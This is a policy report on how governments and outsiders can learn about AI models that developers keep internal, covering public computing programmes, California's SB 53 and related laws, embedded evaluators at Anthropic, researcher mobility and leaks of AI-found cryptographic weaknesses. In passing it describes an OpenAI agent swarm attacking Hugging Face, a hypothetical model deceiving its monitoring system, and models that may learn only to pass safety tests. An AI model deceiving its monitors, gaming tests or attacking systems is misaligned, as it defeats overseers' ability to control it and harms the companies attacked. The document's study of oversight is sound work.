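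Public programmes need methods and data as well as chips. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than five months after Apertus. It took slightly less computing to train than Apertus, yet scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's 150. Switzerland therefore had enough processor hours for a much stronger model, but it lacked some of Moonshot's methods and had ruled out some of the data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model on Apertus, told Ibrahim that full openness means giving up some data and that performance suffers.

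The final training run is also a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on computing for research and training at about $9 billion. Much of that money pays for experiments that a company uses to plan the final run. A public laboratory that could afford only the final run would have to copy its methods from others.

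### The national programmes compared

Most public programmes give many small projects access to computing rather than trying to build one large model. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. It is now becoming permanent, and on 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced an award of $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for coordination, training and support, not for a large new machine. In 2023, a federal task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years for NAIRR.

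| Programme | Computing | Public money | Main users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Shared by federal agencies and companies | $35 million over five years for operations | Researchers and students | Pilot becoming permanent |
| CalCompute (California) | Not yet decided | Depends on the state budget | Researchers working in the public interest | Plan due by January 2027 |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | About 100,000 advanced chips each | Part of a planned €20 billion fund | Companies and researchers | Announced in February 2025 |
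| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 GH200 processors | £225 million | Researchers and government | Opened in July 2025 |
| Genesis Mission (US) | National laboratories' machines, with 100,000 new chips planned at one site | Shared with companies | National laboratories and partners | Ordered in November 2025 |

CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is the least advanced. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a consortium to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, but even the planning depends on funding from the legislature. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is already running but has only half as many processors as Alps.

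The two largest plans rely heavily on companies. The European Commission wants consortia of companies and governments to build up to five gigafactories, with private investors providing much of the money. Trump's Genesis Mission order told the US Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' computers and data in one platform for science and national security. Nvidia and Oracle are to supply one of these laboratories, Argonne, with Solstice, a machine containing 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so Solstice would have about a third of the computing power Prometheus had in May 2026. The department has said companies will pay for much of the equipment in such partnerships and share its use. It has also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

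Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's partners. Their help lets the programme do more on a small budget, but weakens it as a check on AI developers. A researcher who relies on OpenAI's donated access can study only the models OpenAI chooses to offer, which are unlikely to include any it is withholding.

Large machines also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a publicly funded machine that matched today's record and took two years to build would open with about a tenth of the leader's capacity, because the record would have grown about elevenfold (2^(24/7)).

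### What modest public machines can do

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. At AISI's estimated prices, a full attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, so a thousand attempts would cost $46,000. A public research programme could also afford to test AISLE's claim that small open models can spot some of the software flaws used to showcase Mythos Preview.

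Public machines could also make open-weight models a more useful check on a developer that withholds its best models. Universities can download Kimi K3.1 Pro but usually can't afford to run many copies. If each of its roughly three trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights need 1.5 terabytes of memory. That would fill the fast memory of 16 processors on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, at 96 gigabytes each. With 32 processors per copy, to leave memory for processing requests, Alps could run 336 copies, each answering many requests at once. That would be enough to search the software of a country's hospitals for flaws, though a frontier developer could do this much faster.

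Publicly run services can also protect users from being cut off. CSCS offers Swiss academics access to Apertus 1.5 on its own machines. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes a free service for everyone, with over 115,000 processor hours from clusters in more than five countries. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers had to find another model, but an American export order could not have switched off Apertus in Lugano in the same way.

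None of this lets a researcher test a model that stays on its developer's servers. Owning more chips would not have helped AISI measure Mythos Preview if Anthropic had refused it access. But when a company reveals a result or a method, a well-equipped public laboratory can try to reproduce it with open models. Success shows that the company's lead was smaller than it looked, but outsiders learn less from a failure, because the company may have a better model or the laboratory may have missed something.

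### A publicly owned frontier laboratory

Some writers want the public to own a laboratory that could match the leading companies. Konwinski's shared research institution would be a modest version, with a smaller budget than those companies have. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want several countries to pay for such a laboratory together, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2024 the American policy scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued for public AI on national-security grounds. They argued that a government with its own models and engineers would depend less on a few contractors whose interests differ from the public's.

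The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic strengthens that argument, since officials threatened the company partly because they had no equal substitute for Claude. A public laboratory would also not need to withhold a model for profit. If it reached the frontier by itself, no company could be sure that it alone had a new capability, and regulators would have staff who knew from experience what such models can do.

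Keeping up with OpenAI would be very expensive for a public laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about 160 times as many as Alps has. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on computing in 2026. In 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research. If it does so again, a public laboratory without customers would need about $25 billion a year to keep up, for computing alone. Rich countries could afford this together, but they would compete with the companies for chips and engineers.

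The most serious objection is that such a laboratory would concentrate power in the state. A private supplier can refuse a government customer, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but a government that owned the laboratory could appoint its director, classify its work and use its models on the country's own citizens. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in 2024 against merging the West's most advanced AI projects into one, mainly because the merged project would have no rivals strong enough to restrain it.

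Their objection is strongest against a public laboratory that replaces the private ones. A public laboratory that competed with them would make a monopoly less likely, because one more organisation would hold frontier models, but it might withhold as much as they do. If it built a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, it would have the same safety reasons for keeping the model from the public, and its government might also want to withhold it because it would be useful for spying.

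Joint ownership would make secret use harder, because one member government could not easily take a model for itself if the others had to agree. The founding treaty could also require the laboratory to tell every member's parliament about each new capability and to admit outside testers. But governments would need time to negotiate those rules, and more time to build the computers, while the companies' models kept improving. Each government would also have to accept that its partners could stop it from using a model it had helped pay for.

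## Duties to disclose internal use: California's SB 53 and the laws after it

A public laboratory can try to reproduce a withheld capability only if it knows the capability exists. Anthropic voluntarily announced Mythos Preview, as OpenAI did when it published its internal model's theorems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to tell the state about certain risks from models that only their own staff use.

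Most safety testing happens just before a product launch. That suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that it is the wrong approach for AI. Before launch, staff can misuse a model, thieves can steal its weights, and the model can act against its developer's wishes while working on the developer's own systems.

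### Which developers and models SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The definition applies whether or not the developer releases the model. The strictest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

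Both thresholds leave gaps. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 falls below the computing limit, and Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing. An efficient developer could therefore build a strong model that the law doesn't cover. The revenue test works especially badly for withheld models, because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would escape the duties on internal use. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

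The law also covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer doesn't have to report that its model is excellent at mathematics or has put the company a year ahead of its rivals.

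### What a developer must report

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must also describe how the company reviews those risks before releasing a model or using one "extensively" internally. The law doesn't define "extensively".

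The duty to assess internal use is indirect, because the law obliges the company to follow the method it describes in its own framework. The company must then send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law doesn't require the summary to name a model, give a test score or state when staff began using the model.

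The public gets a report on an individual model only when the developer "deploys" it, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Purely internal use does not count as deployment, but a restricted release like Anthropic's to the Glasswing partners probably would, since the partners were using the model to repair their own software.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The internal-use summaries are never published. The office must restrict them to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government,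 but the law does not give it similar permission to share the summaries.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Critical safety incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. These cases are especially relevant to withheld models.

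Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A company would have more to fear from the publicity and from a judge reading its internal records.

### The first year

Because the summaries are secret, outsiders can't tell which companies have filed them or what they contain. But Anthropic let METR read both the public and private versions of one related document, so METR could compare them.

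In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and noted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but it made the speed-up sound smaller than the private evidence suggested.

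Outside reviewers also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A state official who received only a summary of the company's assessment would have had little chance of spotting either problem.

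In the year's best-known incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrow coverage a mistake.

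California's attorney general nevertheless opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain internal records that SB 53 does not require developers to give the state, but only after something has gone wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices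 in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would also have required annual outside audits, but the final law dropped the requirement. The audits would have begun in 2030, and the late start was meant to give a new auditing industry time to grow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which gives outsiders access to a model.

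For a withheld model, audits matter more than faster incident reports. A company must file an incident report only when something goes wrong, but an auditor can ask to see how staff use a model even if it has caused no trouble. The auditor will learn less if the company's framework promises little about internal use, because the company can then comply easily.

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the EU market. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. One of its explanatory recitals adds that the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal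 processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

A model that secretly does part of the work behind a commercial product could therefore count as being on the market. A model that writes training code for the next product is harder to classify. The developer could argue that customers don't depend on the model once the product is finished, and a regulator could reply that the product would not exist without it.

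The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, asks them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. By the time they put a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a report covering how they built it and whether they use it to develop other models. This could reveal months of earlier internal use, but only if the developer eventually puts the model on the market. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, while California makes developers publish their reports on released models.

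### One model from March to September

Suppose that a large developer finishes a model in March 2028, when all these laws are in force, and uses it for research until September. The model exceeds the computing thresholds, the developer never sells it or plans to, and the summaries California requires are due at the end of each quarter. On 10 July the developer discovers that the model has been deceiving the system that monitors it, seriously enough to count as a critical incident in both California and New York.

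| Month | What happens | What the laws make known, and to whom | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Researchers start using the model | California's emergency office gets a risk summary | The public doesn't know that the model exists |
| April | The model writes training code | No regular report is due | Even California doesn't know how use is growing |
| May | The model starts running experiments | No regular report is due | Its results, and how much faster research is going |
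| June | Most staff now use it | California gets its next summary | Test scores, unless the developer chose to include them |
| July | The developer discovers the deception | New York gets a report by 13 July and California by 25 July | The public and rivals hear nothing |
| August | The developer changes its monitoring and carries on | No regular report is due | Whether the new monitoring works |
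| September | The developer retires the model | California gets another summary | How much the model contributed to its successor |

The Illinois auditor might examine the internal use during the year, or only after the model had been retired. The EU's AI Office would probably receive nothing about the model itself, though a report on a product built with its help might mention it. California's public report in January 2029 would include the July incident only in anonymous totals, and without the incident it would not reflect the model at all.

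At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models in September would handle tasks about three times as long as in March. California would have received three summaries by then, so disclosure would be much faster than a lawsuit. But its officials might know only that the developer considered the risk acceptable.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, not just summaries. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

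On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six-person team equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

METR's first large assessment used data that Anthropic provided between 12 August and 29 October, and METR published it a week later. Brinsa explains that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and the dates when most employees got access to models. It also interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models.

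Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Even so, these estimates provided far more information about what was happening inside the company than the public would have learned through any of the disclosure laws.

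METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not check that evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing.

Anthropic's control over what reviewers publish has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. For the embedded team, Anthropic gave up its veto and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»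 з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic used broader redaction rights in the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement, so it will become clear in later assessments whether the narrower terms hold.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

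A law could fix that by requiring developers to have embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November. It could also set rules on redaction and independence, and let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. Until then, the arrangement works only at companies that agree to it, and developers are less likely to volunteer if they have more to hide.

### Reporting capabilities directly

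Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, anticipated much of this in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It argued that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that made them. A company can use such a system to automate the work of researchers, its scarcest resource, while avoiding outside oversight and its competitors' attention. Apollo proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use each system and for what, and set up an internal oversight board. It also proposed that they share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies.

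Apollo's plan would tell governments more than SB 53 does, but most of the controls would still be inside the company. A simpler addition would require every large developer to report its internal models' test scores. For example, the duty could begin 14 days after a model became available to most of the research staff. The report would give that date, the model's scores on an agreed set of tests and the amount of computing used for each test.

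If an internal model scores *I*, the best public model scores *P* and the public frontier rises by *r* points a year, the internal lead in months is

12 × (*I* − *P*) / *r*

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. A hypothetical internal model scoring 181 would be six months ahead at the recent rate of 14 points a year, or three months ahead if progress were twice as fast. With scores for internal models, regulators could see whether the gap was growing, which they cannot tell from product launches.

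A developer could understate its lead by testing its models carelessly or on a small budget. Scores can depend heavily on how much the tester spends running the model, as Lyptus found in hacking, so the rules would need to specify the budget. Outside evaluators would also have to repeat some of the tests. Scores are least informative about open-ended research and political strategy, where good tests are scarce.

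### Security, trade secrets and unread reports

Anthropic's main defence of its redactions is that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories learn how to go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made this argument while acknowledging that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. This is a good reason to hide training methods, but a weaker one to hide a score, from which a rival can learn that something is possible but not how to do it.

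Even a score has some value to a rival or a foreign government. Rivals invest more in a capability once they know that somebody has it, and a state office holding every developer's results would attract spies. Regulators could reduce the danger by receiving scores immediately and publishing them a few months later, but the delay would also keep the public and smaller competitors from seeing the scores when the lead is largest.

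Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that confidential review is not enough because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the tests. An auditor therefore can't compare a company's claims with an accepted standard, as a financial auditor can. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop such standards.

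Reports may also go unread. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review developers' incident reports but not the internal-use summaries, and it gives the office no power to stop a company from using a model. The best reply is that the reports still create a record. A company that makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework, has committed a violation that the attorney general can prove later. This may make executives more careful, but only if somebody eventually compares the reports with what happened.

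### Whether knowing about a model limits its use

Disclosure helps most when people can protect themselves without the model. The NSA's warning about cryptography gave banks and software companies a reason to upgrade, although it did not name the weakened methods. A notice that a developer had an unusually strong hacking model could prompt companies to fix flaws in their systems, though they would find fewer than if they had the model.

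Disclosure does much less when the developer uses the model to improve its own research. METR's finding that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast gave rivals a reason to spend more and legislators a reason to worry. It neither slowed Anthropic down nor gave anyone else access to its internal models. To do either, a law would have to attach consequences to what developers disclose, for example by requiring outside tests before a model above a certain score could work on its successor. Amodei's proposal for legislation moves in that direction by combining evaluators with speed limits on AI that develops AI.

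Public knowledge can lead to such laws. Newsom ordered new rules within weeks of California opening its investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, amid alarm over incidents reported in the news. Confidential summaries are unlikely to create the same pressure, because voters never see them.

The disclosure laws are weakest when the federal government is the user. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that built a model only for the Pentagon might therefore have to report very little to California and nothing to the EU.

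## People who leave, leak or report: the OpenAI dismissals and the cryptography rumours

A company that tells regulators very little about a withheld model still has employees who know what it can do. They can take their know-how to another employer, leak information that usually reaches the public as a rumour, or report what they have seen to an authority, which may then have evidence it can act on.

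### What a departing researcher takes

Much of a researcher's value to a rival is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that none succeeded from published papers alone, and that the teams that got a laser working had learned from people who already had one. In AI, such knowledge includes the early signs that a training run is going wrong and the plausible ideas that a company has already tried and abandoned. A rival that hires the researcher can avoid testing those ideas again.

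Nobody can memorise a model's weights. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive, but taking a private model that way would be theft. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 33 hours, which gives the company time to notice. If the company limited the connection to one megabit per second, the transfer would take 139 days.

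A departing researcher therefore helps a rival build its own model later, if the rival has enough chips. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for most of the performance at the frontier, so a university would gain much less from the same researcher than Meta would. A secret result is easier to take to a new employer than a secret model, since someone who understood the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found could probably explain them in an afternoon.

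### California's ban on non-competes

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set period after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872, and since 2024 the same has applied under its law to agreements signed in other states.

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this rule helps to explain why Silicon Valley overtook the computer industry around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there tended to stay with one company. Engineers in California moved between companies, and their former employers could rarely stop them from using what they had learned, so each company lost some know-how to its neighbours and gained some from them.

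Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using survey data on how often college-educated men changed employers. In the computer industry, they moved more often in Silicon Valley than in clusters outside California. Other Californian computer clusters had similarly high rates, which suggests that state law mattered, not just Silicon Valley's culture. But Californians in other industries were no more mobile than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation. The study also didn't measure how much knowledge workers took with them when they changed jobs.

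Michigan provides a better test because it started allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors in the state changed jobs less often afterwards. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in narrow technical fields, as most frontier AI researchers do.

California's ban on non-competes doesn't protect staff in London. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some departing UK employees to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. Much of what those employees knew would be out of date after a year.

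### Whether staff move between the same few companies

In the summer of 2025 Meta, whose models had fallen behind, set up a laboratory and tried to staff it with researchers from rival companies. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the laboratory. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

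An unofficial list of 44 members of the new laboratory circulated that July. According to the list, about 40% had come from OpenAI and 20% from Google DeepMind. The investment firm SignalFire reported the same year that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Some of Meta's recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. This evidence is rough, but it suggests that frontier researchers mostly move among the few companies that can pay the most and have the most chips.

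This movement makes it harder for any one of those companies to stay ahead of the others, but it helps everyone else less, with some important exceptions. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, joined ByteDance in China in 2025. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and later founded METR, whose evaluators need to know what to ask a developer. Meta has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which may have given the public some of the know-how that left closed laboratories.

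Companies can't lawfully stop researchers from joining competitors by agreeing not to hire one another's staff. In 2010, the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over such agreements. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle their employees' claims. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is therefore more useful for protecting researchers' freedom to change jobs than for getting access to a model.

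### xAI's suit against OpenAI

An employer in California can still sue a former employee who takes trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential files. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, which had much the same effect on him as a non-compete.

The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had hired Li and others to obtain xAI's source code and its methods for running data centres. OpenAI denied the allegation. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but not by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

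In some states, a judge can stop an employee from taking a new job that would inevitably lead them to use their old employer's secrets. A California appeals court rejected that theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), so a company there generally needs evidence that someone copied or used its secrets, or threatened to. Researchers can leave safely if they take only their skills, but the line between a skill and a secret is unclear when, for example, a researcher remembers why an experiment failed.

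The public learns nothing from any of this, because the new employer has paid for the know-how and has the same reasons as the old one to keep it secret.

### How word of the cryptographic findings spread

The laboratories' talks with the US government about cryptography stayed secret for months, VandeHei writes, but by October a few outsiders had noticed that OpenAI's huge release of mathematics contained no cryptography. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, passed on a question from Scott Aaronson's blog asking why. The omission was odd because AI could clearly do such work. In July Anthropic had announced that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and HAWK's designers had then withdrawn it from the US standards process.

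The leaks began after Anthropic showed some of its work to outsiders. On 16 November it gave several cryptographers the theoretical lattice results that it later published. They were members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The next day cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), reports that the agenda on the meeting's website had included a session on Anthropic's results. Somebody later shortened the session's title to "discussion", and the AI commentator Andrew Curran noticed the change.

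*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on 25 November that AI laboratories almost certainly had one or more major cryptographic results. He also predicted that some of the algorithms would break systems in use. Two days later he said he had specific information about one theoretical result, which would not endanger any existing system. He had also heard many rumours about other findings, some of which would be an immediate danger if they were true.

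Social media users soon stopped making that distinction. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Over the weekend, people claimed that a laboratory could now do this quickly. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, quotes one of them warning that anybody would be able to impersonate the authorities that vouch for websites. Musk said he had heard from a few people the rumour about RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was examining the claim by Monday.

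People with inside knowledge added to the confusion. Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic, posted a link to a statement that the review group had not yet published. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers briefed on the result, posted a hash of the main paper's title, which is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, so Hoskinson could later prove that he had known the title without revealing it. But anyone can compute the hash of a guess and see whether it matches. Aaronson (2026) describes in *Now It Can Be Told* how Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to guess titles until one matched. Adding a random string to the title before hashing it would have prevented this. The title named the mathematical problem and how fast the new algorithm solved it, so specialists knew where to look.

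Anthropic published the papers that evening, 30 November. The table compares the main rumours with what emerged over the next week.

| Rumour | What emerged |
|---|---|
| Laboratories had unpublished cryptographic breakthroughs | True: Anthropic published the lattice papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that they had found other weaknesses |
| The result Aaronson knew about did not endanger existing systems | True: the attack needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists |
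| A laboratory had broken RSA-2048 | No evidence: the papers did not concern RSA |
| Laboratories also had findings that threatened cryptography in use | Partly true: the weaknesses affect current systems, but officials saw no immediate and widespread threat |

Outsiders could not have sorted the true rumours from the false ones at the time. Martin reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a very significant result and that it was not about RSA. The post was accurate, but readers could not check it. People could learn from the rumours that something existed, but not what to repair.

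### Whether the leaks hastened disclosure

The rumours probably did not make Anthropic publish the lattice papers early. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation said that Anthropic had planned to publish on 25 November, then moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and then to the 30th, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic had chosen a date before Aaronson's first post and then missed it. Aaronson didn't understand why Anthropic had not released a harmless paper once people were talking about it.

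The rumours may have had more influence on how the secret weaknesses were handled. The NSA issued its warning two days after the lattice papers came out, but VandeHei attributes the timing to the agency's alarm at the laboratories' progress. There is better evidence of influence on the companies, which confirmed their findings only after the *Financial Times* had named them and a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Caputo and colleagues describe the government and the laboratories working together to calm people down. The leak probably forced the companies to identify themselves sooner than they would have chosen, but it did not make them publish their methods or name the affected standards.

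The more dangerous secret leaked later. Drake blamed the early rumours on a review circle that was too large and used ordinary workplace chat software. Aaronson was writing about Anthropic's lattice results within nine days of the company sharing them with that circle. Anthropic had reportedly known of the weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography since at least October, but before December the public had only untraceable rumours that may have been about it. A company can keep a finding secret for longer by telling fewer people, and it has the most reason to do so when the finding is dangerous or valuable.

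### Theft by foreign states

A foreign intelligence service can obtain what a departing researcher can't lawfully take, including weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computers for the benefit of China. Stealing a model's weights would immediately end the developer's monopoly on it, though the developer may not know this. But the thief would have the same reasons for secrecy as the developer, and the public would be no better able to limit what either did.

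### The dismissals at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR published its report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

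OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company did not say what the information was. An earlier statement, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), accused them of mishandling it "outside established company procedures".

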